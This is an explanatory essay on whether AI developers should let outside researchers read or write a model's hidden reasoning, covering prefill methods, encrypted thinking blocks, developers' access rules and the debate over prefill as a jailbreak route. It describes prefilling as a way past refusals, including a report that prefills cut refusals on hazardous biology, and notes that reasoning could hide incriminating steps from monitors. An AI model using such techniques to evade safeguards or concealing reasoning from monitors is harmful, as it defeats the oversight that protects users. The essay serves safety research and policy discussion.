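# Should developers let outside researchers write into a model's hidden reasoning?

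## What hidden reasoning is and what it means to write into it

Hidden reasoning is text that an AI model generates before its answer and that the model's developer withholds, summarises or returns only in encrypted form. Leading language models generate reasoning to work through hard questions. It can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers. Users can read and change any of the reasoning of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Customers reach a closed model only over the network, and they usually get a summary of its reasoning at most and can't change it.

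Some safety researchers want to be able to change a model's hidden reasoning so they can test which lines affect its answer. A line probably mattered if replacing it changes the answer, but it may have had no effect if the answer stays the same whatever the line contains. Developers fear that the same permission would help people defeat safeguards and copy their models. Both the researchers' hope and the developers' fear depend on how a model produces text.

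### How a model reasons in text

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software that runs the model draws one of these tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Repeating this produces the whole answer, and each token depends on all the tokens before it.

A reasoning model is a language model that its developer has trained to use the loop for scratch work. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, says that o1 learned to break hard steps into simpler ones, correct its mistakes and switch approach when one failed. It learned this through reinforcement learning, a method that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The scratch work is ordinary text, as Ronacher's *What Is Reasoning* (2026) shows with an open-weight OpenAI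 model. The model generates a special marker, then its working, then another marker, then the answer. A separate program sorts the working and the answer into different streams, and the reasoning is hidden when the first stream isn't passed on.

A model can use its written reasoning as part of its computation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is so for the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. While a Transformer computes a token, information moves up through a fixed stack of layers and cannot come back down. A result from the upper layers reaches the lower ones only after the model has written it out as a token. Any long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, which acts as working memory. The text can still be an incomplete record, because a model can do short pieces of reasoning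 inside its layers. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even on hard tasks, the written part could look harmless while the incriminating part stays unwritten.

Inserted text can affect a model's answer for the same reason that the model's own written reasoning can. The model computes each token from the text before it, and nothing within the section marked as the model's own records who wrote each word. If the model generates reasoning r, it draws its answer from P(answer | prompt, r), the probability of each possible answer given the prompt and that reasoning. If a researcher replaces r with an altered version, r′, the model draws from P(answer | prompt, r′) instead.

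A model left to itself could have produced many different r's for the same prompt, so its overall tendency is an average across them:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(r | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, r), summed over every possible r

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue from this that studying one reasoning text is not enough, because it is a single draw from a wide distribution. A researcher who can write into the reasoning can choose r instead of leaving it to chance, then compare the answers that follow from different choices.

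### Five operations on one example

Researchers reach a closed model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The customer's program assembles each request, which typically contains the whole conversation so far, including the model's own earlier messages. This arrangement does not by itself stop the customer from writing some of the model's messages. A prefill is text that a user supplies and the model treats as its own earlier output. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older guide that new company rules have since superseded, recommended prefills to customers for purposes such as fixing the format of an answer. In its example, the user asks for Claude's favourite colour and supplies an opening that ends "it would be green because", and the model continues from there.

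Arithmetic is a better example of reasoning because anyone can check it. *Thinking*, Anthropic's current documentation, uses the question "What is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462?" The working follows Euclid's method, which divides the larger number by the smaller, then the smaller by the remainder, and so on until the remainder is zero.

> 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
> 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
> 147 = 7 × 21 + 0
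> so the answer is 21

Suppose these lines are the model's full reasoning, and a researcher wants to know what would make the model answer 7. This is a tempting mistake because 7 divides both numbers but isn't the largest number that does.

The simplest method to try is a partial-turn prefill of the answer, in which the researcher writes the opening words of the model's reply and the model generates the rest. If the researcher writes "The greatest common divisor is 7, because", the model may defend 7 or correct it halfway through the sentence. This involves no hidden reasoning if the researcher has turned reasoning off, as Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) did when they used this method in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*.

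With a full-turn prefill, the researcher instead writes a complete earlier message containing a false claim, "The greatest common divisor is 7", puts it in the conversation history as if the model had written it, and adds a user message asking for a final answer. The model then writes the whole reply itself, with fresh reasoning if reasoning is on, and can repeat the claim or drop it.

To write into the reasoning itself, the researcher can prefill the scratch work with "Both numbers are divisible by 7, so" and let the model continue. The model still determines the rest of the working, where it ends, and the answer. Wang and colleagues cut their inserted reasoning off mid-sentence to force the model to keep reasoning before it replied. Some closed models accept no text in the reasoning, so for those the team put an imitation of a reasoning passage in the visible answer, which is a weaker test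 of the same thing.

A researcher can run a finer test by editing a sentence inside finished reasoning, for example by changing the second line to "462 = 3 × 147 + 14". If the lines below it stay, the working still ends in 21, and the model will probably answer 21 whether or not the second line mattered. To test whether it matters, the researcher can delete everything below it and let the model continue from there. A model that carries the false remainder forward will get 147 = 10 × 14 + 7, then 14 = 2 × 7 + 0, and answer 7, while a model that checks the line will arrive at 21.

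In resampling, the researcher cuts the reasoning at a chosen point, say after the first line, and has the model generate the rest many times. The researcher controls only where to cut and adds no outside words. The share of runs that end in 21 estimates P(21 | prompt, first line). Doing the same from the end of the second line gives another estimate, and the difference between the two shows how much the second line changed the probability of 21. In their main experiments, Macar and colleagues ran 100 continuations for each sentence. With 100 runs, a rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about five percentage points, so detecting small effects takes more runs.

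Researchers can also use resampling to make an edit, by generating many candidate sentences and keeping one with the meaning they want. Macar and colleagues call this kind of edit "on-policy", because the model could plausibly have written the sentence itself, and call a handwritten sentence "off-policy". The difference affects how a model responds to an edit, and therefore how far an experimenter can trust the result.

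### Reading and writing are separate permissions

Read access lets people see the full, unsummarised reasoning. Write access lets them insert, replace or delete reasoning text and have the model continue from the result. A developer can grant one without the other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, showed its raw reasoning, but Anthropic does not let customers prefill a response from its older models while reasoning is on.

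Letting researchers write into the reasoning without letting them read it is harder. A researcher can prefill the start of the reasoning blind, since the model has written nothing yet. But to edit the second line of Euclid's method, the researcher must know that the line exists and what it contains. Editing a summary instead would not change the reasoning at Anthropic, where a different model writes the summaries and the reasoning model never receives them. For resampling, a developer could in principle cut the reasoning at a numbered position and return only the new answers, but the researcher would still have to read the text to learn which idea had made the difference.

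This is one reason so much of the research uses open-weight models, where downloading the model gives researchers both permissions. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), a study of private information in reasoning, excludes closed models partly because many do not expose their raw reasoning, and adds that open models give full control over how they run. Findings from such work apply to the strongest closed models only to the extent that those models resemble the open ones.

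### How hiding became the norm

OpenAI started the practice of hiding a model's reasoning with o1 on 12 September 2024. The company said it wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of, for example, manipulation of the user. This required the reasoning to be unrestricted, so OpenAI would not train it to follow company policies, and it did not want to show users reasoning that hadn't been trained that way. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages. Customers still paid for the hidden tokens, which Willison called frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

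Anthropic at first let users see its model's reasoning. *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) presented this as a help to trust and to alignment research, where contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answer had exposed possible deception. Anthropic encrypted only rare passages on subjects such as dangerous weapons. The post also warned that the visible text might help people design jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent), and that models might come to hide some of their reasoning if they learned in training that it would be displayed. Korbak and colleagues later warned that showing reasoning to users would push developers to train it to look safe, making it unreliable for monitoring, but they did not recommend for or against showing it.

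The openness lasted about three months. With Claude 4 in May 2025, Anthropic began using a smaller model to condense long reasoning, at first in only about 5 per cent of cases. It told customers who needed the raw text to ask its sales team about a "Developer Mode". Anthropic said the purpose was to keep reasoning visible to users "while better securing our models", according to Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025).

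Google made a similar change at about the same time. It had already removed raw reasoning from its API, and a Google employee confirmed in *Massive Regression*, a complaint thread on the company's forum, that it had now removed it from AI Studio, its website for developers. Google publicly justified the change mostly on grounds of convenience, since few users of its consumer app read the reasoning. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* quotes the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati on a commercial motive, which is that competitors can use raw reasoning for distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). Kambhampati also offered an explanation he called cynical, that OpenAI hid its models' reasoning because people would notice how incoherent it was.

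*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (May 2026) describes hidden reasoning as a protection that OpenAI introduced and Anthropic and Google later adopted. No setting in Anthropic's API now returns the raw reasoning text, and its newest models return a summary only if the customer asks for one.

### How a thinking block travels

Hiding the reasoning creates a practical problem, because the model needs it again later. Suppose a user asks about the weather in Paris. The model reasons, requests data from a weather service and stops. The customer's program fetches the data and sends it back, and the model must then continue the same response. If the developer's server has kept no record of the exchange, the customer's program must also send back the reasoning, even though the developer does not want the customer to see it.

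A thinking block is an encrypted package in which the developer returns reasoning to the customer, who sends it back on the next turn. In Anthropic's version, the block has a readable field, which holds a summary or nothing, and a field named "signature", which holds the full reasoning in encrypted form. The customer can't read the encrypted reasoning or write into it, and returns the block unchanged. The server then checks that Claude generated the block, decrypts it and puts the original reasoning back into the prompt. If the block came without a summary and the customer types something into the readable field, the server ignores it.

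The other large developers use much the same design. Google's *Gemini thinking* tells customers who manage their own conversation history to resend every such package exactly as it arrived. OpenAI offers encrypted "reasoning items" for the same purpose, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI updates its new Responses API rapidly with MCP support* reports that these let customers reuse earlier reasoning even if they forbid OpenAI to store their data.

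Encryption protects the block but doesn't prevent changes to the conversation around it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a further check on the company's newest models. The server compares the instructions, tools and messages before a block with those that originally produced it. If they differ, the server returns an error, or drops the block if the customer has chosen that option. Anthropic acknowledges that such edits have legitimate uses, but says it added the check because distillation campaigns commonly rely on them. The check also applies to an experimenter who wants to keep a model's reasoning and vary the question that led to it.

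### Who the outside researchers are

Outside researchers study a model without working for the company that built it. They include academics, independent researchers, non-profit evaluators such as METR, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. They often work together. Wang and colleagues, for example, come from two American universities, a research centre called Constellation and the UK institute. Macar and Bogdan did their study through MATS, a training programme for safety researchers.

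The line between inside and outside researchers is not always clear. Korbak and colleagues include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as evaluators and academics. A safety researcher at one of those companies is an outsider to the other two companies' models, and also works for a competitor. Outside researchers also differ widely in their access. A government institute can negotiate directly with a developer over what it may see and do, while independent researchers often have only an ordinary customer account and are limited to experiments that the customer rules allow.

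## What developers allow in December 2026

In December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google neither show customers a model's raw reasoning nor accept text written into it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, does both. The companies also have different rules for the text around the reasoning, such as the opening words of the answer and earlier messages.

There is less evidence about other developers. Google Cloud, which hosts other companies' models, returns the reasoning of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in a readable field. *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, a documentation page for LiteLLM, a tool that passes requests to many developers' models, lists Mistral as accepting a prefilled answer. It also still lists Anthropic, whose newer models reject prefills, so the Mistral entry may be out of date too. API rules matter less for DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Mistral, because all four have released models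 that researchers can download and run with full control.

In the table, "silent" means that the developer's documentation does not cover the point, and "not checked" means that the table gives no information about it.

| Developer | Read raw reasoning | Prefill an answer | Write reasoning | Edit the conversation around it | Reason given for the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No, summaries only | Silent | No | From GPT-6.2, rewording or inserting earlier content removes the reasoning | Distillation |
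| Anthropic | No, summaries only | No, from the Claude 4.6 models on | No | On the newest models, an edit causes an error or removes the reasoning | Distillation, for the rule on edits |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 to 3.5) | No, summaries only | Silent | No | Silent | Silent |
| DeepSeek | Yes | Yes, in beta | Yes, in beta | Silent | No limits to explain |
| Moonshot | Yes, for Kimi K2 Thinking on Google Cloud | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
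| Mistral | Not checked | Yes, on third-party evidence | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| xAI | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Alibaba | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

### DeepSeek still accepts written reasoning

DeepSeek lets customers write into a model's reasoning through a beta feature called prefix completion. The customer ends the conversation with a message written as if by the model and marks it as a prefix, and the model must begin its answer with that text. According to DeepSeek's technical reference, *Chat Completions API*, a separate field in the same message still accepts reasoning text. In the earlier example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, a researcher could put "Both numbers are divisible by 7, so" in the reasoning field and see whether the model answers 7.

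DeepSeek doesn't specify there whether the model continues an unfinished passage of reasoning or treats it as complete and answers immediately, so an experimenter would have to test this. The difference matters because a model that can keep reasoning has a chance to catch the mistake before it answers.

DeepSeek also returns the model's own reasoning in full, and can report the probability of each token in it, along with up to 20 of the most likely alternatives. These probabilities can reduce the number of runs a researcher needs. For example, where the model has written "so the answer is", they show directly how likely it was to continue with 21, whereas 100 resampled runs would only give an estimate. But they cover only one token at a time, so the researcher still has to run the model repeatedly to learn how often it reaches 21 after several more lines of working.

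The large American developers share less of this information. An article carried by the technology publisher O'Reilly reports that Google returns probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, that OpenAI stopped returning any with its GPT-5 models and that Anthropic never has. None of the three lets customers write their own reasoning tokens. The article states that this is true of every major provider, but DeepSeek's beta feature is an exception.

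DeepSeek also handles reasoning from earlier turns as plain text. According to its guide *思考模式* ("Thinking Mode"), if a request gives the model tools, such as a weather service, the customer must send back all the earlier reasoning, and the server adds it to the model's context. If the request has no tools, the server ignores any earlier reasoning. The guide describes no signature or other check on the returned text, so a researcher could probably alter it before sending it back, though DeepSeek does not offer this as a feature.

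OpenAI and Anthropic now give distillation as the main reason for their limits. DeepSeek once presented it as a benefit, telling customers in an older guide that they received the reasoning so that they could "view, display, and distill it".

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI customers can request a summary of the reasoning, although for the latest models they may first have to verify their organisation. They can't read or write the reasoning itself, which travels in encrypted items. They can, however, write whole messages in the model's name, which is called full-turn prefill. One of OpenAI's examples gives GPT-6.2 Astra a history that includes the message "Root cause: cache invalidation race", written as if by the model, and then asks it for a plan to fix the fault. A researcher could use the same format to test whether the model accepts a diagnosis it never made. OpenAI's guide to reasoning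 models doesn't address partial-turn prefill.

With GPT-6.2, OpenAI began checking the conversation around the reasoning. If a customer inserts or rewrites something before a reasoning item, the server removes the reasoning item and the model answers without it. Deleting a whole earlier message does not by itself trigger the removal. A researcher can therefore delete a message containing evidence and test whether the model, with its old reasoning intact, still reaches the same conclusion, but can't run the same test by rewording the evidence.

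The server also removes reasoning when a customer moves the conversation to another organisation, another family of models or a less capable model in the same family. OpenAI describes these removals as safeguards against distillation. The request still goes through, and the response lists what the server removed. An experimenter who doesn't read that list could attribute a result to reasoning that the model never received.

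On models that support the choice, OpenAI lets customers keep all reasoning from earlier turns out of the model's context, which shows whether the model needed any of it, but they can't remove a single sentence to see whether it mattered.

Google publishes fewer rules. Its guide covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, up to Gemini 3.5. Customers must return the encrypted reasoning unchanged. The guide has no rule against changing the messages around it and describes no check that would detect such a change. It also does not address prefilled answers or explain why Google returns summaries of the reasoning instead of the full text. Google charges for every token of the full reasoning, even though customers receive only summaries.

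### How Anthropic withdrew prefill

Anthropic's rules have changed the most. In 2025 its documentation still recommended prefilling, which it called a "powerful technique" and presented as unique to Claude. A customer could start Claude's reply with an opening curly bracket to make it go straight to structured data, or with a character's name to keep it in role during a long game. Anthropic said a few prefilled sentences could greatly improve results when Claude was not performing as expected.

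Anthropic withdrew the technique with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Unlike earlier models, Opus 4.6 does not let users of the public API prefill the start of the model's reply, according to a footnote in its safety report, the *System Card* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 also rejects prefills, according to the *Model Migration Guide*, which advises customers to switch to other features. The usual replacement is structured output, which makes the model answer in a format the customer defines. This gives customers clean data, but it does not let researchers choose the model's opening words.

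Customers who try a prefill on a newer model get an error. Databricks user cormierjohn reported in *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message* that the error for Claude Opus 4.7 reads, "The conversation must end with a user message." The rule also blocks the imitation reasoning that Wang and colleagues used as a substitute on closed models.

The footnote recording the change gives no reason for it. The O'Reilly article suggests one legitimate reason, that prefilling gives attackers another way to manipulate a model. It argues that developers could screen prefills with the classifiers they already run on prompts.

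In the following months Anthropic also removed the option to switch reasoning off, which experimenters had used. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, still allowed this except at the highest effort settings. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that reasoning is always on in Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. OpenAI has the same rule for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Researchers can ask these models for less reasoning, but cannot compare the same model's answers with and without it.

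Researchers also can't rely on getting around the limits by asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer. On Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, a safety classifier may block requests that push for this, and Anthropic puts these refusals in their own category, "reasoning_extraction".

### Preserved thinking

Until September 2026, customers could change the conversation around a thinking block, but not the block itself. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) date the first limit on such changes to 1 September, when the company released Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic calls the new system "preserved thinking", and its central part is the prefix check.

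The prefix is everything before a thinking block: the system prompt (the customer's standing instructions), the list of tools and all earlier messages. Suppose a researcher asks Claude for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and Claude returns a thinking block with its working and the answer 21. To test whether Claude will notice when its old reasoning no longer fits the question, the researcher changes the original question to 1071 and 460, leaves the block and the answer as they were, and asks "Are you sure?" in a new message. The server returns an error because the prefix has changed.

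If the researcher has chosen the drop option, the request succeeds and the response lists the dropped blocks, but Claude answers "Are you sure?" without having seen its earlier working. Let q be the original question, q′ the altered one and r the reasoning. The experiment compares

P(next answer | q, r) with P(next answer | q′, r)

and the drop option gives P(next answer | q′) in place of the second quantity. Two things have now changed, the question and the presence of the reasoning, so a difference between the results can't be put down to either one. The researcher could drop the reasoning in both cases and get a fair comparison, but it would answer a different question.

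Anthropic warns that dropping blocks can greatly increase the number of tokens Claude generates, and recommends doing so only as a stopgap. Customers with ordinary reasons to edit a conversation can instead change the tools or add instructions partway through without touching the earlier text, or have the API summarise the older messages. None of these options lets a customer reword an earlier message and keep the reasoning that followed it.

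Whether the check applies depends on the model and sometimes on the age of the account. Anthropic began with new accounts, where it sees the most distillation-related abuse.

| Claude model | Prefix check applies to | Only the original or a linked account can reuse the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | All accounts | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Accounts created from 31 August 2026 | Yes |
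| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 | Accounts created from 31 August 2026 | No |

As a result, two research groups with the same budget and model can have different permissions. A group that opened its account in July 2026 can change the question before an Opus 5.5 thinking block and keep the block, but a group that tries to replicate the experiment from an account opened in October gets an error. Neither group can run the experiment on Fable 5.2.

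Buying access through another company does not reliably avoid the check. Anthropic also applies it on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenRouter, a reseller that passes requests to several providers, tells customers that some providers of Fable 5.1 already return the error and that the rest could start at any time.

On the models marked "yes" in the table, preserved thinking also lets Claude read a block only when it is sent by the account that created it or a linked account, such as another in the same organisation. If any other account sends the block, the server drops it and the request continues without an error. Anthropic says this account binding protects people whose transcripts leak or circulate, because encrypted reasoning can contain private information that a person checking the transcript would not see. It also says the binding makes it harder for distillers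 to carry on from a new account after Anthropic bans the old one. As a result, readers at another institution can't use a transcript published with a paper to continue the experiment with the original reasoning in place.

Each model can also read only some other models' blocks. Opus 5.5 can't read reasoning from Fable 5.1, for example, although Fable 5.1 can read reasoning from Opus 5.5. Anthropic says it restricts transfers from more advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards. This prevents researchers from giving a weaker model a stronger model's reasoning to see how much of the difference in ability the reasoning accounts for.

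Anthropic says it uses the prefix check to guard against distillation, because edits to earlier turns can expose the encrypted reasoning. It says that distillers often work on an industrial scale with thousands of fake accounts, and that a model trained by distillation can gain Claude's abilities without the safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. Anthropic does not give a figure for how much copying the check prevents.

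Customers can still add to the end of a conversation, which leaves some room for experiments. Anthropic supports conversations in which another company's model takes a turn. The customer appends that turn as ordinary text, and Claude's earlier thinking blocks stay valid. A researcher can therefore give Claude a complete earlier message that it didn't write, followed by a question about it. This method, called a full-turn prefill, tests how Claude treats a claim made in its own voice, but it can't show which line of Claude's hidden reasoning led to an answer.

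### What Anthropic kept for its own audits

Anthropic has kept partial-turn prefill for its own use. Its tests of new models include an automated audit, in which one AI model (the auditor) tries to draw bad behaviour out of another (the target). For Opus 4.6, the auditor was a version of Claude Opus 4.5 without the usual safety training, and it ran about 2,400 investigations, three for each of roughly 770 starting instructions. Anthropic says the auditor can write the target's instructions, play the user, invent tools and their results, rewind the conversation to try another approach, and prefill the target's turns. The same version of Opus 4.5 then scores the transcripts for traits such as deception or cooperation with misuse.

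Anthropic says in a footnote that its auditor can still prefill partial turns on Opus 4.6, which the public can't do, because this gives "some modest additional value" in getting the model to describe itself. Anthropic tells the scoring model that behaviour seen in response to a partial-turn prefill is not an opportunity for real-world misuse, and so shouldn't count towards many of the scores. It also changed the auditor's instructions for every model it tests, so that the auditor uses full-turn prefill more and partial-turn prefill less than in past audits.

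Discounting behaviour that appears only after partial-turn prefill makes sense if the scores are meant to measure what customers could get the released product to do, because customers no longer have that feature. But it makes the scores a poorer guide to the model itself. If Opus 4.6 did something harmful only after the auditor had started its sentence, many of the published averages would not reflect that tendency.

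The same audit tested harmful full-turn prefills, which customers can still write, and found Opus 4.6 slightly more resistant to them than Opus 4.5. A second footnote calls partial-turn prefill the "more powerful" technique. Together with the note to the scoring model, this suggests that Anthropic withdrew partial-turn prefill at least partly because of misuse, though it does not say so there.

The exception is narrower than write access to hidden reasoning. The footnotes are about incomplete assistant turns, and Anthropic does not say there whether the auditor can also write into the target's reasoning.

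Anthropic has released an open-source version of its system, called Petri, so outsiders can run a similar audit. But the public API limits them to full-turn prefill on Opus 4.6, so they can't reproduce any of Anthropic's findings that depended on starting a sentence and letting the model finish it.

### Whether researchers are exempt

The API rules from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek in the documents above include no exemption for researchers. DeepSeek hardly needs one, since any customer can use its beta feature. Anthropic's alternatives to editing are for customers building products, and an academic with an ordinary account gets the same error as everyone else. OpenAI lists when its server removes reasoning and gives no separate rule for research accounts.

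The closest thing to a published concession is continued access to a retired model. When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, it said in its release notes that researchers could request continued access through its External Researcher Access Program. This is of some use for experiments with prefilled text, because Opus 4.1 predates the prefill change in Opus 4.6. However, Anthropic did not promise in the notes that prefill would keep working, and its older models never accepted a prefill while reasoning was on.

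Developers can also make arrangements that their public documentation doesn't mention. In 2025 Anthropic invited customers who needed raw reasoning to contact its sales team, and a research group might negotiate write access in the same way. Without such an agreement, a researcher who wants to edit a model's reasoning in December 2026 can use DeepSeek's beta feature or download an open-weight model.

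## The dispute over closing write access to everyone

In the winter of 2024–25, OpenAI and Anthropic staff publicly discussed whether any customer should be able to write the opening of a model's answer, which is called prefilling. On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, an Anthropic employee, evhub, had asked in *evhub's Shortform* what the company should be doing differently. Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI, suggested that Anthropic disable prefilling in its API.

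Sanders gave a safety reason and a competitive one. Prefilling was a known way to jailbreak models, and as far as he knew, no model resisted it perfectly. OpenAI had already disabled it, even though customers loved the extra control. He thought all the major developers might do the same, but the longer some kept offering it, the more likely everyone was to give up on disabling it. He was open to the counterargument that prefilling does little harm beyond what other jailbreaks make possible.

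LessWrong readers vote separately on whether a comment is worth reading and whether they agree with it. Sanders's comment scored 20 on the first and minus 6 on the second, and he edited it to ask why people disagreed. One reader replied at length, and another, Abhinav Pola, took Sanders's side. A reply on Anthropic's behalf gave one reason for keeping the feature: "we think Constitutional Classifiers are robust to prefill." It was apparently written after the company announced its new safety classifiers on 3 February 2025.

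Sanders mainly meant partial-turn prefills, though he noted that OpenAI also allowed full-turn prefills, as it still does. Nobody in the exchange mentioned hidden reasoning, but the arguments apply to it too, because text inserted into the reasoning also makes a model continue from words it didn't generate. Hidden reasoning also has commercial value and may contain private data, so developers have more reasons to close access to it.

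### How much safety the restriction buys

The case for closing write access to everyone holds only if that access lets some people get harmful output more easily than they could by another route, and the developer's other safeguards fail to stop them.

Showing that prefilling works as a jailbreak doesn't establish the first premise. Suppose an attacker must spend at least c₁ in time and money on a jailbreak that uses prefilling, and at least c₂ on one that doesn't. Closing prefill raises the minimum from the smaller of the two to c₂, so it changes nothing if c₂ was already the smaller. Pola reported in evhub's thread that full-turn prefills made Claude 3.5 Sonnet refuse far fewer questions about hazardous biology. That result is relevant to c₁ but provides little evidence about c₂. It also involved complete messages, which customers could still have written under Sanders's proposal.

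The reader who replied at length thought that removing prefill was not on "the cost-robustness pareto frontier", meaning developers could get the same protection while giving up less, or more protection while giving up the same amount. The reader didn't name a better measure, but Anthropic named one in its reply, a classifier that checks a model's output. Such a classifier can in principle block dangerous instructions however the user obtained them, and if it does so reliably, customers can keep prefill.

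*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, reported that a prototype had withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Pola answered that the public test of the system had covered too narrow a range of prefills to justify keeping the feature. Anthropic's researchers later conceded in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that "no defenses are perfectly robust".

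The classifiers also have a limited scope. Anthropic's researchers present them mainly as a way to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sanders's example of a prefill was "Yes, genocide is good because", and a classifier that looks for weapons instructions isn't designed to block the rest of that sentence. Classifiers can therefore replace a ban on prefilling only if developers extend them to other subjects or the outputs they miss do little damage.

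A jailbreak can now harm a developer far more than it could when Sanders wrote. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. It did so because of what Anthropic called "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to comply (quoted in Willison, 2026). A company facing that penalty has reason to close even minor routes to a jailbreak. But Anthropic had already stopped accepting prefills on its new models, and doing so did not prevent the order.

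The two sides also lack a common measure of how severe a jailbreak is. When Anthropic proposed a severity scale, it said that developers and governments had no agreed framework. Without one, Sanders's description of the feature as a "known weakness" and the sceptics' claim that it causes "little extra harm" can both be accurate.

### Present misuse against later risks

The long reply to Sanders was mostly about priorities. Its author thought that AI companies generally shouldn't put resistance to jailbreaks ahead of other concerns, except as practice for future problems, and that switching off a feature was not useful practice. The author expected measures like this one to reduce direct harm now but increase risk in the long term.

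Lost research is one plausible source of the long-term harm, though the reply doesn't explain how that harm would arise. Wang and colleagues note that studies of alignment and jailbreaking often rely on prefilled outputs, as do protocols for AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing damage even if its developer can't trust it. If closing prefill slows such work, developers will understand their later and more dangerous models less well. This harm could outweigh the misuse prevented only if researchers can learn something from experiments on the strongest closed models that they can't learn from open-weight models.

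The author also compared the size of the harms, arguing that most people would want the total risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, to stay below roughly 0.25 per cent, and that AI companies do not plan to meet any such standard. The author therefore felt less inclined to demand responsible behaviour over smaller costs, such as $30 billion a year. That last step is weak on its own, because a company's failure to control a large risk doesn't excuse it from controlling a small one unless work on the small one makes the large one worse. The author believed that such work does make the large risk worse, but for prefill this remains a prediction.

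Supporters of closing write access can also cite the author's concession that developers would probably need strong resistance to jailbreaks once models became somewhat better at helping people make biological weapons. Even at the time, the author thought making public models harder to jailbreak was probably worthwhile if researchers also got a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The author tentatively favoured releasing such models to the public too, but worried that this would set a bad precedent for more powerful ones. Closing write access in the public API is compatible with most of this position, provided that researchers can get access another way.

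### Whether developers must move together

Sanders's argument about holdouts depends on the assumption that developers compete on prefill, with enough customers changing supplier to get it that other developers would restore it to win them back. Another comment in evhub's thread made a related point about industry controls in general. If nine of ten providers have strong controls and the tenth lets people use its API to train harmful AI, someone will train harmful AI.

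This "weakest link" argument can count against closing as well as for it. Suppose attackers can move freely between providers and care only about a model's ability. If the developer of the best model that allows writing closes write access, attackers will switch to the second best. The benefit of closing therefore depends on the gap in ability between the two models, and is close to zero when the second is just behind. Open-weight models will always allow writing, so even if every API provider closed write access, the ability available to attackers would fall by at most the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one.

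Events since then have not gone as Sanders feared. Anthropic kept prefill for about another year, and there is no sign that OpenAI restored it in response. Anthropic then withdrew it even though some rivals still offered it. Companies that kept prefill don't seem to have put much pressure on either Anthropic or OpenAI.

O'Reilly's article argues that the commercial pressure could still grow, because developers who want more control may move to cheaper and more open models. Its example is DeepSeek R1, which rose to the top of US app stores and which many scientists use, largely because of its openness. App store rankings are poor evidence about write access, since few people download a chatbot to edit its reasoning. Use by scientists is more relevant, but the article doesn't separate the appeal of editing the reasoning from that of reading it or running the model on one's own computers.

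### Whether Anthropic adopted Sanders's argument

With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic blocked partial-turn prefills but left full-turn ones alone, as Sanders had asked. But its published reasons don't show that his argument persuaded the company. Its audit scoring hints at a concern about misuse, which would fit his safety argument, but Anthropic later said it limited edits around hidden reasoning because of distillation, which Sanders hadn't mentioned. Nothing it has published on the change mentions an industry norm.

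The timing is odd if the classifiers were the main reason for keeping prefill. *Constitutional Classifiers++* came out in January 2026, a month before the withdrawal, and describes them as "practical and efficient safeguards". If the 2025 version made prefilling safe, Anthropic had no reason to remove it once the classifiers improved. Anthropic may have wanted a second layer of protection, or may have decided that too few customers still needed prefill. It hasn't said why it withdrew the feature, so the withdrawal is weak evidence that classifiers had failed to protect against prefill.

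### What customers lose

Both OpenAI and Anthropic now sell their leading models without partial-turn prefill, so most customers can evidently manage without it, though they do lose something. According to O'Reilly's article, a customer who knows how an answer should begin must now ask for that opening and hope to get it. Structured output, the usual replacement, may also lower the quality of what the model writes.

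Customers also lose the ability to repair part of an answer. Suppose a program needs a ten-paragraph report, each paragraph has an independent 90 per cent chance of being right, and the program can tell which ones are wrong. With prefill, it can keep everything before the first mistake and generate only the rest. If it checks each paragraph as it arrives, it generates about 11 paragraphs on average (10 ÷ 0.9). Without prefill, it must start again whenever any paragraph is wrong. All ten are right only 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰), so it generates about 29 paragraphs on average. Real mistakes aren't independent and programs often miss them, so the saving would usually be smaller.

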